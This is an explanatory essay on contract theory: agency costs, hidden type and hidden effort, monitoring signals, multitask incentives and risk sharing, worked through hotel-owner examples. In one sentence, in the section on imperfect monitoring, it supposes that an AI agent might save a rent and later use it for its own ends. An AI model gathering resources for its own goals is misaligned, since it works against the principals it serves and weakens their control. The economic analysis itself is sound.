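# What contract theory predicts when a principal can observe an agent's type and effort

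## What are agency costs, type and effort?

Contract theory is the branch of economics that studies agreements between people when one knows something the other does not. Its central case is delegation, in which a principal hands a task to an agent and sets the terms. The agent may want something different from the principal. Landlords who let fields to tenants, clients who hire lawyers and investors who leave their savings with brokers are all principals. An agency cost is what the principal loses because someone other than her carries out the task.

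In 1776, long before contract theory, Adam Smith wrote that nobody could expect the directors of a joint-stock company to guard other people's money as anxiously as partners guard their own. He also reported French landowners' complaints that sharecroppers used the landlord's cattle for haulage, which earned them profits they could keep, instead of ploughing, which earned profits they had to share. Laffont and Martimort (2001), in *The Theory of Incentives I*, a textbook on the relation between one principal and one agent, treat this use of the cattle as an early example of conduct that the principal cannot see.

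People delegate anyway, because they lack the time or skill to do everything themselves and specialists do many things better. Laffont and Martimort argue that delegation causes a loss only if the agent both has different aims from the principal and has private information. An agent that shared the principal's aims would do what she wanted without inducement. An agent with different aims but no private information would cause no loss either, since the principal could offer a contract that "perfectly controls the agent".

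### An owner and her manager

When a woman who owns a small hotel hires a manager to run it, she is the principal and he is the agent. The contract sets out what he must do, what she will pay and what the pay depends on. His outside option is what he gets if he refuses the contract, such as a job elsewhere at 40,000 a year. He would turn down any contract worth less to him than that.

Suppose the hotel brings in 100,000 a year before the manager's pay if he works hard at filling it, and 70,000 if he does only enough to keep it open. He would want 10,000 to take on the burden of working hard. Economists call this effort, a term that covers any conduct that affects the result and that the agent would not choose unprompted. For example, passing over a cousin for head chef counts as effort if the manager would rather hire the cousin.

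Hard work here adds 30,000 and costs 10,000, so it is worthwhile. If the owner knew everything relevant and could put it all in the contract, she would require hard work and pay 50,000. In this outcome, called the first best, he would be exactly as well off as in the other job, and she would keep 50,000.

Now suppose the owner cannot see whether he works hard, and the cheapest contract that gets him to do so leaves him 8,000 a year better off than his outside option. This 8,000 is a rent, and the owner keeps 42,000. If no other contract would be better for her, this is the second best, the best outcome she can get when something is hidden. Laffont and Martimort measure the agency cost as the gap between the principal's first-best and second-best profit, which is 8,000 here.

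The manager receives the 8,000, so it is not wasted. But if the rent needed to get hard work from him had been more than 20,000, the owner would have done better to accept low effort, pay a flat 40,000 and keep 30,000 from a half-empty hotel. She would then earn 20,000 less than in the first best, and the manager would be no richer. A principal with a hidden-information problem can lose money by paying the agent more than he needs or by settling for less than he could do, and often she does some of both.

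### The three parts of agency cost

The best-known breakdown of agency costs comes from Jensen and Meckling's *Theory of the Firm* (1976), a paper on the ownership of companies. The paper defines an agency relationship as a contract under which one or more people engage another to perform a service for them and give that person some authority to make decisions. It then defines agency costs as the sum of three items.

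The principal spends money on monitoring. The hotel owner pays a bookkeeper to go through the receipts and limits what the manager may spend without asking her.

The agent spends money to show that it can be trusted, which Jensen and Meckling call bonding. The manager might pay for an outside audit of his own accounts, or agree to sign no contract above a certain sum. Such a limit is costly even if no cash changes hands, because the manager will also miss some good contracts.

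The remaining agency cost is the residual loss. Even after the owner and manager have done all the monitoring and bonding worth doing, the manager's decisions will still differ somewhat from the ones that would suit the owner best. For example, he furnishes his office a little too well and buys linen from a friend. The residual loss is the money value of that difference to the owner.

Jensen and Meckling consider a founder who runs his own company and then sells part of it. As sole owner, he bears the full cost of every dollar the company spends on thick carpets or other comforts. After he sells 5% of the shares, each of those dollars costs him only 95 cents, so he spends more on comforts. Investors who foresee this pay less for the shares, and under Jensen and Meckling's assumptions the founder bears the whole fall in the company's value. He therefore has a reason to invite auditors in and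 agree to a contract that lets outsiders restrict this spending, because doing so raises the price at which he can sell. Jensen and Meckling add that comforts are probably not the most important part of his conflict with outside investors. As his stake shrinks, he has less reason to look for profitable new ventures, and the company may lose far more from missing those ventures than from his spending on comforts.

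They also deny that any of this is inefficient. The company is worth less than it would be if the manager complied with the owners' wishes at no cost, but they argue that calling the arrangement inefficient for that reason is like calling an economy wasteful because iron ore is not free. This is fair as long as costless compliance is purely imaginary. The argument is somewhat weaker if a new kind of agent makes compliance much cheaper, because costless compliance is then a rough forecast of what owners can expect.

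Jensen and Meckling's three items do not correspond exactly to the single gap that Laffont and Martimort measure. In the textbook's basic models the principal cannot buy monitoring and the agent cannot buy bonding, so the entire cost lies in what the principal pays and what she forgoes. Jensen and Meckling also use "monitoring" to mean much more than observation. A footnote extends it to budget restrictions, pay policies, operating rules and every other means by which the principal tries to control the agent. On that reading, the 8,000 that the hotel owner leaves her manager belongs under monitoring, although nobody has observed anything. The broad definition also affects how to read their conclusion that agency costs will be positive as long as monitoring costs are, because free monitoring in this sense would let the principal make the agent comply at no cost, which is a stronger power than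 being able to observe the agent at no cost.

### What the principal cannot see

Laffont and Martimort sort information problems into three groups, and the sorting depends on what is missing and who is missing it.

A type is a fixed fact about the agent that matters to the principal, such as its costs, ability or goals. The agent may know its type before it signs the contract, while the principal does not. This is called hidden type, or adverse selection, an older term from insurance. In the textbook's model, the agent produces a quantity q at a cost of θ per unit. The agent knows whether θ is low or high, but the principal knows only the probability of each. Similarly, the hotel manager knows at his interview whether he enjoys looking after guests or wants two years on his CV, but the owner does not.

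The agent may also do something after signing that the principal cannot observe, which is called hidden effort or moral hazard. In the simplest version, the agent chooses between two levels of effort, e = 0 and e = 1. The higher level has a disutility ψ for the agent and raises the probability of a good result from π₀ to π₁. The problem arises only if the result depends partly on luck. If a hotel's bookings depended only on the manager's work, the owner could infer his effort from them. But a full hotel in June may be due to his work or to a festival in town.

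The remaining problem, non-verifiability, arises even when the principal and the agent know the same things. A fact is verifiable if it can be proved to whoever enforces the contract, usually a court. The owner and the manager may both know that the welcome at the front desk has turned cold, but neither could prove it to a judge, so a clause that cut the manager's pay for coldness would be worth very little. In the standard benchmark, where effort is no longer hidden, Laffont and Martimort assume that both the principal and the court can observe it. In practice, the principal can often observe effort but not prove it in court.

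In their textbook, Laffont and Martimort use "hidden knowledge" as another name for hidden type, and even suggest that it is the better name, without separating what agents know about themselves from what they know about the world. Their examples of the first kind include the insured driver who alone knows how good a driver he is and the arms manufacturer that knows its own costs. Examples of the second include the tenant farmer who alone sees the weather, the lawyer who alone knows how hard the case is, and the manager who alone knows the state of business. The algebra is the same for both kinds, since θ can stand for a manager's skill or the state of his market, but the difference matters greatly to anyone who proposes to solve the problem by inspecting the agent. Here, hidden knowledge will therefore mean only what the agent knows, and the principal does not, about the task or the world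 beyond the agent's own type. For example, the hotel manager has heard from two tour operators that they are dropping the town next spring, which the owner could not learn even from a complete account of the manager's character and working hours.

The four problems occur together in most jobs. The manager with two years in mind may also be idle in the afternoons, know about the tour operators and keep a cold front desk.

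### What the standard model takes for granted

The predictions of the theory rest on a set of assumptions about the principal's powers, and most of them are generous to her.

The principal makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. The manager can accept the terms or go to his other job, but he cannot haggle. Laffont and Martimort make this assumption to set aside bargaining, which is a separate subject. The principal therefore keeps any gain from the relationship unless hidden information forces her to share it.

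The models assume that a court enforces the contract and penalizes anyone who breaches it. No one breaches the contract in these models, so the court never imposes a penalty. Laffont and Martimort caution that the assumption still isn't harmless, because judges may themselves need a reason to enforce contracts properly.

The principal can commit to a contract, which matters because the best contract often contains terms that she will later want to change. Suppose the owner offers two contracts, one that a manager who finds the work easy will choose and one that a manager who finds it hard will choose. His choice reveals his type, and she would then like to break the agreement and offer him the lowest pay his type would accept. If he expects this, he will not choose honestly. Laffont and Martimort distinguish such a breach, which hurts one side, from a renegotiation, to which both sides agree.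 Renegotiation can also do harm, because if the agent expects a later concession, even one that helps both sides, his earlier incentives change.

The principal knows every action open to the agent. In the model of hidden effort, she cannot tell which level of effort the agent chose, but she knows the two possible levels, what each costs the agent and how each changes the odds of a good result. She needs this information to work out what pay will make the agent prefer the action she wants. If the manager can do something she hasn't thought of, such as quietly steering guests to a rival for a commission, her calculation leaves it out, and the pay she chose may even encourage it.

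The theory also assumes that both parties pursue their own interests and calculate correctly. The principal knows how common each type is, but not which type she is facing. She can write a contract as complicated as she likes, and in the basic version the two deal with each other only once. Later sections drop the assumptions about the principal's powers one at a time.

### If the principal could look

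People have hoped to eliminate hidden effort by recording it since at least 1835, when Charles Babbage, the designer of early computing machines, wrote that factory machinery might be made to count its own work as a steam engine counted its strokes. In the passage, which Laffont and Martimort quote, he expected both masters and workmen to gain and to have one less thing to quarrel about. With an AI system as the agent, the same hope extends to goals, because people may one day be able to examine what the system is aiming at as well as what it does. A principal who could observe both directly would know the agent's effort and its type, as far as its goals go, but some agency costs could remain. Laffont and Martimort say that a principal can perfectly control an agent with no private information, but an agent whose goals and conduct are visible can still know things about the task that the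 principal does not. The principal may also have to pay to observe the agent, be unable to prove to anyone else what she has seen, or be unable to keep her own side of the agreement.

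## What do hidden type and hidden effort cost the principal?

A principal's gain from observing an agent depends on how much she loses when she can't observe him. Part of that loss goes to the agent as rent, and the rest benefits no one. The proportions differ between hidden type and hidden effort. The examples below keep the standard assumptions about the principal's powers.

### A supplier that knows its own costs

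Suppose the hotel owner wants to buy q units of a product, which are worth 20q − q²/2 to her. Another unit is then worth about 20 − q, so each unit is worth slightly less than the one before. The owner knows that the supplier's cost per unit is equally likely to be 4 or 8, but only the supplier knows which it is. The supplier's outside option is 0, so it accepts any contract that covers its costs.

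If the owner knew the supplier's cost, she would keep buying until another unit was worth no more to her than it cost to make. She would buy 16 units from a low-cost supplier for 64, or 12 units from a high-cost supplier for 96. Either payment would exactly cover the supplier's costs. Her profit would be 128 with the low-cost supplier and 72 with the high-cost supplier, which averages 100.

When the owner does not know the supplier's cost, she cannot simply offer both contracts and let the supplier choose. The contract meant for a low-cost supplier only covers its costs, so it would instead sell her 12 units for 96, spend 48 making them, and keep the other 48. The owner could prevent this by raising the payment for 16 units from 64 to 112, so that a low-cost supplier earned 48 from either contract. Her average profit would then be 76.

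The owner can do better by buying less from the high-cost supplier. A low-cost supplier that poses as a high-cost one gains 4 on every unit it sells, so its rent depends on how many units the high-cost contract specifies. If the owner cuts that contract from 12 units to 11, she loses 0.5 when the cost is high and saves 4 of rent when it is low. Since the two are equally likely, the cut is worth making. Each further cut loses more than the last but saves the same 4. Going from 9 units to 8 loses 3.5, and going from 8 to 7 would lose 4.5, so she stops at 8.

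| | Units | Payment | Supplier's rent | Owner's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner knows the cost is 4 | 16 | 64 | 0 | 128 |
| Owner knows the cost is 8 | 12 | 96 | 0 | 72 |
| Cost hidden, actually 4 | 16 | 96 | 32 | 96 |
| Cost hidden, actually 8 | 8 | 64 | 0 | 64 |

When the supplier's cost is hidden, the owner's average profit falls by 20, to 80. Of that 20, 16 is a transfer to the low-cost supplier, who earns a rent of 32 half the time. The other 4 is waste, because half the time the supplier is high-cost and makes four fewer units, which together would have been worth 8 more to the owner than they cost to make.

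### The general result

Laffont and Martimort derive the same pattern for any value S(q) that rises more and more slowly with quantity. Let θ₁ be the low cost, θ₂ the high cost and ν the probability that the cost is low. The principal offers a payment t₁ for q₁ units and a payment t₂ for q₂ units. Each type accepts only if its contract covers its cost, which gives two participation constraints:

t₁ − θ₁q₁ ≥ 0 and t₂ − θ₂q₂ ≥ 0

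Each type must also like its own contract at least as well as the other one, which gives two incentive constraints:

t₁ − θ₁q₁ ≥ t₂ − θ₁q₂ and t₂ − θ₂q₂ ≥ t₁ − θ₂q₁

The principal pays the high-cost agent just enough to cover its cost, so t₂ = θ₂q₂. A low-cost agent that took this contract would make (θ₂ − θ₁)q₂, and the principal has to leave it the same amount under its own contract. The low-cost agent is then sure to participate. The high-cost agent has no wish to switch, because it would lose money on the larger order. The principal's expected profit is therefore

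ν[S(q₁) − θ₁q₁] + (1 − ν)[S(q₂) − θ₂q₂] − ν(θ₂ − θ₁)q₂

The last term is the expected rent. It does not contain q₁, so the principal has no reason to move the low-cost agent's output away from its first-best level, where S′(q₁) = θ₁. Economists call this "no distortion at the top". The rent does depend on q₂, and the best choice of q₂ satisfies

S′(q₂) = θ₂ + [ν/(1 − ν)](θ₂ − θ₁)

In the supplier example, the right-hand side is 12, so the owner buys from the high-cost supplier as though each unit cost 12 to make instead of 8.

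As low-cost suppliers become more common, the owner pays the rent more often and cuts her order from high-cost suppliers further. If three suppliers in four had low costs, she would buy nothing from a high-cost one, which Laffont and Martimort call shut-down. She would earn 96 on average, compared with 114 if she knew the cost. The low-cost supplier would get no rent, since it could no longer gain by posing as a high-cost one, so the entire difference of 18 would be waste.

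Laffont and Martimort prove that the owner could not do better with a more elaborate procedure, such as a long interview or a list of twenty contracts. Under any procedure, each type of supplier ends up with some quantity and some payment. The owner could offer those two results directly as a menu, and each type would pick its own, because it already preferred that result to everything else the procedure could have given it. This is the revelation principle, and it means that 80 is the most she can earn without learning more about the supplier. A regulator who wanted to recover the wasted 4 would face the same difficulty, because the regulator would not know the supplier's cost either.

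The loss also depends on when the supplier learns its cost. Suppose it learns this only after signing, cannot then withdraw, and cares only about its average earnings. The owner could charge it 100 for the right to deliver any quantity q and receive 20q − q²/2 in return. After learning its cost, the supplier would deliver 16 units or 12, as in the first best. It would gain 28 or lose 28, breaking even on average, and the owner would get her full 100. The supplier would still know its cost when the owner did not, but it would earn no rent because it had no private information when it agreed to the terms.

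### Three agents whose effort the principal cannot see

A similar sale can remove the cost of hidden effort, though not for every agent. Suppose the owner has a project that succeeds with probability 0.8 if the agent works and 0.4 if it does not. She sees only whether the project succeeds, so the agent's pay can depend on nothing else. With π₁ and π₀ for the two probabilities, ψ for the burden of work and u for the agent's utility from pay, the agent works if

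(π₁ − π₀) × [u(pay after success) − u(pay after failure)] ≥ ψ

The agent will make the effort only if the increase in the probability of success, multiplied by how much better off success makes the agent, is at least as large as the burden of the effort. To accept the contract, the agent must also expect to be at least as well off as it would be with its outside option.

Hidden effort need not reduce the owner's earnings if the agent is risk neutral, meaning it cares only about its average earnings, and can bear any loss. Suppose success is worth 25 to the owner and failure is worth nothing. For the agent, the burden of working is equivalent to losing 4, and its outside option is 0. Work raises the project's expected value from 10 to 20, so in the first best the agent works and the owner earns 20 − 4 = 16. She can earn the same without seeing any effort by selling the agent the project for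 a fixed 16. The agent then breaks even on average if it works and expects to lose 6 if it idles. The agent need not risk as much as 16. It would also work if the owner paid it 6 after a success and collected 4 from it after a failure.

Suppose the agent has no money, so the owner cannot collect anything after a failure. Economists call this limited liability. The lowest she can pay is 0, and to make working worthwhile she has to pay 10 after a success, because 0.4 × 10 just covers the burden of 4. An agent that works then expects 8 in pay and keeps a rent of 4. The owner earns 12 instead of 16, which is still better than the 10 she would earn by paying nothing and letting the agent idle. Because the agent works as before, her loss is entirely a transfer to the agent.

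If success is worth only 15, work is still worthwhile, since it adds 6 to the expected value and costs 4. But the owner would have to pay 8 on average to get that extra 6, so she stops asking for work, pays nothing and earns 6. She would earn 8 if she could observe effort, and nobody gains the 2 she loses. Hidden effort also raises the value that success must exceed for her to want work from 10 to 20.

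The rent falls by 1 for every 1 the agent can afford to lose, and it reaches zero once the agent can lose 4. In the textbook chapter *Further Topics in Moral Hazard*, Rasmusen (2005) suggests this as a possible reason for companies to prefer hiring rich people. It also explains why principals ask for deposits. For example, contractors who built San Francisco's BART railway had to post performance bonds of 100 percent.

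An agent may instead have enough money but dislike risk. Suppose its utility from pay is the square root of the amount, so a rise from 1 to 4 means as much to it as a rise from 4 to 9. Working lowers its utility by 2, and its outside option gives it a utility of 3. If the owner could see the work, she would pay a flat 25, because √25 − 2 = 3. When she can't see it, success has to add 5 to the agent's utility, because working raises the chance of success by 0.4 and 0.4 × 5 = 2. She can do this by paying 36 after success and 1 after failure, which gives the agent a utility from pay of 6 or 1. If it works, this averages 5, leaving 3 after subtracting the 2 for effort.

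Average pay under this contract is 29, so the owner pays 4 more than she would for visible effort. The extra 4 is a net loss, because it only compensates the agent for the risk it now bears and leaves it no better off. Hidden effort may also lead the owner to settle for an idle agent, which would take the job for a flat 9. She would pay for visible effort if success was worth more than 40, but for hidden effort only if success was worth more than 50.

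### When observing effort is worth nothing

In the model in Harris and Raviv's *Optimal Incentive Contracts with Imperfect Information* (1979), the payoff depends on the agent's effort and on a random state, meaning everything outside the agent's control, such as the weather. They prove that observing effort can make both parties better off only if the agent dislikes risk and the principal cannot observe the state.

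When the agent is risk-neutral, the proof generalizes the sale of the project. Any contract that makes pay depend on effort can be replaced with one under which the agent pays the principal a fixed amount, equal to her average earnings under the original contract, and keeps everything the project brings in. The principal earns the same average without any risk. The agent can work as before and be equally well off on average, and may do better by changing its effort now that it keeps every gain. Neither would therefore pay to have effort observed.

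When the principal can observe the state, she can work out the effort from the payoff. If the hotel owner knew how many guests the June festival had brought, she could infer her manager's contribution from the bookings. Harris and Raviv describe a contract that uses this. The parties set a standard payoff for each state, and the agent receives an agreed sum plus or minus any difference between the actual payoff and the standard. A manager whose hotel was half empty would pay for the shortfall in festival week but might owe nothing in a quiet week.

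Both results also hold when the agent sees the state before choosing its effort, as long as the parties sign the contract before either knows the state and the agent's preferences satisfy one technical assumption. Signing first also protected the owner from the supplier that learned its cost only afterward.

The risk-neutral result also requires that the replacement contract can impose losses of any size on the agent, a condition that appears only in the proof. The agent without money was risk neutral too, yet observing its effort would have been worth 4 to the owner when success was worth 25. All of that 4 would have come from the agent. Observation would have increased the parties' combined payoff only when success was worth 15, by the 2 that they otherwise lose. A principal may therefore be willing to pay much more to observe an agent than the two of them together would gain from it.

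### Does imperfect monitoring alone give the agent a rent?

An agent whose interests differ from the principal's does not necessarily earn a rent, even if she monitors it imperfectly. This matters for AI risk because an AI agent might save a rent and later use it for its own ends. The agent that bought the project earned no rent, although it had different interests and nobody monitored it. The agent that disliked risk also earned no rent, although its hidden effort cost the owner 4.

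In these models, poor monitoring alone does not give the agent a rent. When effort is hidden, the agent earns a rent only if a limit on its losses rules out the penalties that would otherwise keep its average pay down. The rent also depends on the agent's outside option. If the agent without money could earn 3 elsewhere, the same contract would leave it a rent of only 1. If it could earn 4 or more, it would have no rent, because the owner would have to pay that much to hire it. When type is hidden, the agent earns a rent only if it knows its type before it signs.

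When an agent's rent comes from a floor on losses, competition from applicants who offer to work for less does not remove it. Suppose a second penniless agent offers to take the project for a success payment of 8 instead of 10. Working would raise its expected pay by only 3.2, which is less than the burden of 4, so it would take the job and idle. The owner would earn 6.8 instead of 12, so she does best to turn the cheaper agent away.

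Rasmusen gives a similar example in which a company hires an executive whose pay cannot fall below zero. The contract that gets him to work leaves him with 12.5, compared with 5 elsewhere, so other executives want the job too. The company still earns 337.5, compared with 195 from an idle executive. Rasmusen uses this idea to explain unemployment, following a 1984 model by Carl Shapiro and Joseph Stiglitz. If every firm pays more than is necessary to attract workers, firms hire fewer of them, and the unemployed would be glad to take the jobs at lower pay.

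An agent can also get more than its outside option because it has bargaining power. A surgeon with no rivals could demand a high fee even from a patient who could observe all of the surgeon's work. The standard model assumes that only the principal makes an offer, so none of the rents in these examples come from the agent's bargaining power.

### Which signals belong in a contract

Most principals can see something between nothing and everything, such as a timesheet or a customer's complaint. Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, asked when such partial information would improve a contract based on the result alone. He assumed an agent that dislikes risk. His answer starts from a formula for the best pay. If the principal is risk neutral, pay w(x) after result x satisfies

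1/u′(w(x)) = λ + μ × fₐ(x, a)/f(x, a)

Here f(x, a) is the probability of result x when the agent's effort is a, and fₐ is the rate at which that probability changes with effort. λ and μ come from the participation and incentive constraints. If μ were 0, pay would be the same after every result and the agent would bear no risk. Holmstrom proves that μ is positive when effort is hidden. Pay is therefore above its no-risk level after results that harder work makes more likely, and below it after results that harder work makes less likely.

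Under the formula, pay depends on how strongly output indicates effort, and higher output is not always stronger evidence of effort. *Lectures on the Theory of Contracts* (Stole, 1993) gives an example with three levels of output. An agent that works hard produces low output with probability 0.4, medium output with probability 0.1 and high output with probability 0.5. For an idle agent, the probabilities are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Medium output is therefore four times as likely from an idle agent as from a hardworking one, while low output is only 1.25 times as likely. As a result, the best contract pays least for medium output, even though the principal prefers it to low output.

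Holmstrom likens the formula to inferring the agent's effort from the result, but admits the comparison is imperfect. The principal already knows what a rational agent will do under the contract she wrote. When the project fails and she pays 1 instead of 36, both parties know that the agent worked. She has to pay the lower amount anyway, because an agent that expected 36 even after a failure would not have worked.

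Holmstrom's main result is that any further signal about effort, however imprecise, can make both parties better off. The signal has to add something to what the result already reveals. Formally, a signal s adds nothing if the joint probability of x and s splits into two parts,

f(x, s, a) = y(x, a) × z(x, s)

so that s no longer depends on effort once the principal knows x. Pay should depend on every signal that fails to split in this way and on none that does, because a useless signal only adds risk.

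In the earlier example, hidden effort raised the risk-averse agent's average pay from 25 to 29. Suppose the owner also receives a letter of thanks from a customer with probability 0.5 if the agent works and 0.4 if it idles, and that these probabilities are the same whether or not the project succeeds. The letter is weak evidence of effort, but the best contract that uses it lowers average pay from 29 to about 28.7. The theorem guarantees an improvement but not its size. Here the owner would lose money if collecting the letters cost her more than about 0.3.

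A signal can be useful even if the agent has no influence over it. The hotel manager doesn't affect the June festival, but the owner should still consider it, because it makes a full hotel weaker evidence of the manager's work. The theorem also excludes some facts that look relevant. If a driver's care affects only the chance of an accident and not the damage, the size of the damage contains no information about care. Insurance should then cover the whole loss apart from a fixed deductible. Holmstrom thinks this is roughly true of many situations.

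Harris and Raviv had already studied imperfect monitoring and reached an apparently stronger conclusion. In their model, the best contract pays the agent by a schedule if the monitor's report is acceptable and a low fixed sum otherwise. They compare the low payment to dismissal and suggest that their result explains why so many employment contracts take this form. Holmstrom objects that they consider only monitors that have some chance of catching any shirking, and that such monitors are nearly as good as observing effort directly.

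The project shows why. Suppose a spot check catches an idle agent half the time and never accuses one that works. The owner offers a flat 25, or nothing if the check catches the agent idle. An agent that works gets 3, as before, while an idle one gets 2.5 on average, so the agent works. The owner pays only 25 and recovers the full 4, even though the check misses half of all idleness. The check works this well because it never makes a false accusation, and few real monitors are that reliable.

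James Mirrlees showed in 1974 that a principal who can impose unlimited punishments can come as close as she likes to the first best if output follows a bell curve around the agent's effort. Stole outlines the proof. Very low output is then strong evidence of idleness, so the principal can reserve a terrible punishment for output so low that a hard-working agent would almost never produce it, and pay a flat wage otherwise. No such punishment would help with the project, because an agent that works still fails one time in five. In practice, laws and the agent's limited wealth also restrict how severe punishments can be.

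### When the agent has several tasks

In the models so far, the agent has only one task. In his Nobel Prize lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) describes how his work moved from narrow models of pay for performance to models in which employees have several tasks and firms rely on much besides pay. The central paper in that change is Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. It tries to explain why so many employees receive fixed wages, even where employers have good measures of output and workers respond strongly to bonuses.

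Its leading example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills on the tests. Holmstrom and Milgrom report that in 1989 a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, gave pupils the answers to questions on a statewide test to improve her performance rating.

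In their model, the agent divides its attention among tasks, which the principal measures with varying accuracy or cannot measure at all. If the agent's burden depends only on its total attention, higher pay for one task draws attention away from the others. The harder the other tasks are to measure, the weaker the incentive should be for the task the principal can measure. Sometimes it is best to offer no incentive, as opponents of test-based pay had argued.

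Rasmusen offers a simpler version that is easy to illustrate with numbers. An agent divides a working day between a task that the owner can measure and one that she cannot. A full day on the measured task would be worth 1 to her, and a full day on the other would be worth 2. The agent's burden is e₁² + e₂², where e₁ and e₂ are the shares of the day it gives to the measured and unmeasured tasks. It has to work the whole day, so it prefers an even split.

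In the first best, the agent spends a quarter of the day on the measured task and the rest on the other, for a surplus of 1.125. Under a flat wage, the agent splits the day evenly and the surplus is 1. If the owner instead pays the agent the full value of its measured output, which would be the perfect incentive if that were the only task, the agent spends three quarters of the day on it and the surplus falls to 0.625. The owner could improve on the flat wage with a payment based on measured output only by charging the agent for producing it.

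This result depends on what the agent would do without a bonus. In a second version of the model, Rasmusen lets the agent spend part of the day idle. Under a flat wage, the agent does nothing and the surplus is 0. With a bonus equal to the value of measured output, it spends half the day on the measured task and no time on the other, for a surplus of 0.25, still far below 1.125. A flat wage therefore suits an agent that is willing to work and only needs to divide its time sensibly, but an agent that would otherwise idle needs the bonus, even though it will neglect everything the bonus doesn't cover.

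Selling the agent the project does not solve this problem, even if the agent is risk neutral and can bear any loss. The sale worked because the buyer received everything the project produced. A teacher cannot collect the value of a pupil's curiosity twenty years later, and if nobody can measure that value, no contract can pass it on to her. Holmstrom and Milgrom therefore point out that their results do not depend on risk aversion. Harris and Raviv's result does not apply here because they assume that both parties can observe the entire payoff.

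Employers have other ways to direct workers' attention. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that an employer can encourage a task either by rewarding it or by removing the rewards for whatever competes with it. This may be why a salesperson on commission is allowed to run personal errands during the day while an official on a fixed salary is not. The commission gives the salesperson a financial reason to return to work that the official lacks. An employer can also redesign the jobs, giving the easily measured tasks to one worker with strong incentives and the other tasks to a second worker with weak ones. For example, a school could have one teacher for basic skills and another for higher-level thinking.

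Holmstrom and Milgrom cite evidence that electronics firms tend to employ their own sales staff, instead of using independent representatives, when some aspects of selling are hard to measure. They also note that franchise owners face strong incentives, while the managers of identical company-owned shops receive no incentive pay. These patterns fit the theory, but they do not show which part of it explains them. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that electronics firms may employ their own staff because independent representatives' incentives are too strong for work that is hard to measure, or because employers can more easily stop their own staff from selling competing products.

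Observing effort directly would solve the problem in Rasmusen's example, because the owner could then pay for time on each task separately. If she paid 0.5 per day for the measured task and 1.5 per day for the other, the agent would choose to spend a quarter of its day on the first and three quarters on the second, even if it were free to idle. She could take back the agent's surplus with a fixed charge and keep the full 1.125, minus the cost of observing effort.

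## What happens when type and effort are both observed?

A principal who can observe an agent's type and effort, and write both into a contract, doesn't have to base pay on results. She can decide what the agent should do, pay the agent for doing it, and pay less for anything else.

Suppose the hotel owner hires a builder to fit a new kitchen and reimburses the bills for materials and subcontractors. The bills come to θ − e, with all figures in thousands. The builder's type θ is what the bills would be if it didn't try to save money, and is either 20 or 22. Its effort e is the amount it saves by comparing prices and checking the subcontractors' work. This effort is as bad for the builder as losing e²/8, so each further saving is harder than the last. The builder could make 5 on another job. This is a simplified version of a procurement model that Laffont and Martimort take from work by Laffont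 and Jean Tirole.

The owner first works out how much effort to ask for.

| Saving on the bills | Burden on the builder | Net gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 8 | 0 |

The best saving is 4 for every type of builder. Any further saving would burden the builder more than it would benefit the owner.

Next she sets the fee at 7, the least the builder will accept, since it needs 5 to match its other job and 2 to make up for the burden. In total she spends 23 on a builder of type 20 and 25 on a builder of type 22.

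Finally, the owner has to make sure that the builder does what it agreed to do. Slacking would spare it a burden of at most 2, so it will comply if slacking would lose it more than 2 of its fee. Laffont and Martimort allow the court to punish a disobedient agent heavily, but a mild penalty is enough when detection is certain. The owner can therefore deter even a builder with no money by withholding its pay. The builder never slacks under this contract, so the threat costs neither side anything.

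The owner could also set a price for effort and let the builder choose how much to exert. *Base (Symmetric Information) Model for Contract Theory*, a set of lecture notes (Mackie-Mason, 2008), shows how this works when luck doesn't affect the outcome. The principal pays for each unit of effort what that unit is worth to her, then adjusts a fixed sum until the agent is only just willing to accept. Here she would pay 1 for every 1 that the builder's effort saves, plus a fixed 3. The builder would again choose 4 and end up with 4 + 3 − 2 = 5.

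Under either contract, the owner has to know what the builder could earn elsewhere. Mackie-Mason points out that if she does not, the two sides will have to bargain, and the builder will generally do better than its outside option. Complete information therefore includes the builder's outside option as well as its effort and ability.

### Who bears the risk

Most results depend partly on luck, so the contract must also settle who gains from good luck and who loses from bad. Suppose result xᵢ has probability pᵢ(e) when the agent's effort is e. The principal chooses an effort and a payment tᵢ for each result to maximize

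Σ pᵢ(e) V(xᵢ − tᵢ)

where V is her utility from what she keeps. Her only constraint is that the agent must accept:

Σ pᵢ(e) u(tᵢ) − v(e) ≥ U₀

Here u is the agent's utility from pay, v(e) is the burden of effort and U₀ is the utility of its outside option. The incentive constraint from the hidden-effort problem has gone, because the contract itself fixes the effort. For any given effort, the best payments satisfy

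V′(xᵢ − tᵢ) / u′(tᵢ) = λ for every result i

This is the Borch rule, named after the insurance economist Karl Borch. V′ is what a little more money is worth to the principal, u′ is what it is worth to the agent, and λ is a constant. The ratio V′/u′ has to be the same after every result. If it were higher after a failure than after a success, money would matter relatively more to the principal after a failure. The agent could then accept slightly less after a failure in return for slightly more after a success, and both would be better off. They can keep improving the contract this way until the ratios are equal.

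If the principal is risk neutral, V′ is the same after every result, so u′ must be as well. For an agent that dislikes risk, u′ takes a different value at every level of pay, so its pay has to be flat. The amount is

t = u⁻¹(U₀ + v(e))

which is the sum that just makes up for the outside option and the burden of the work. An agent whose effort was hidden would take this flat wage and idle. When the principal can see effort, the threat of withholding pay motivates the agent, and the pay itself can protect it fully from risk.

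Stole notes that if only the principal dislikes risk, the agent bears all of it. The agent keeps whatever the project brings in and pays her a fixed sum. This is the same contract as selling the project to a risk-neutral agent, but its purpose here is to insure the principal.

If the principal and the agent both dislike risk, they share it. Suppose a project brings in 100 or 36 with equal probability, and each party's utility from money is the square root of the amount. Working lowers the agent's utility by 1, and its outside option gives it a utility of 3. Under the Borch rule, the agent gets the same fraction of either result, and a quarter is just enough for it to accept. It receives 25 or 9, which gives it an average utility of 4, or 3 after subtracting the effort of working. A fixed payment of 16 would give the agent the same utility, but it would lower the principal's average utility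 from 6.93 to 6.82. Pay that rises with results therefore does not prove that effort is hidden. A landlord who watched his tenant all day might still prefer a share of the crop to a fixed rent if both feared a bad harvest.

### What a conflict of goals costs

Laffont and Martimort argue in their introduction that a conflict of goals alone causes no incentive problem if the agent has no private information. They show in the supplier model that the principal then does as well by delegating as she would by doing the work herself at the agent's cost.

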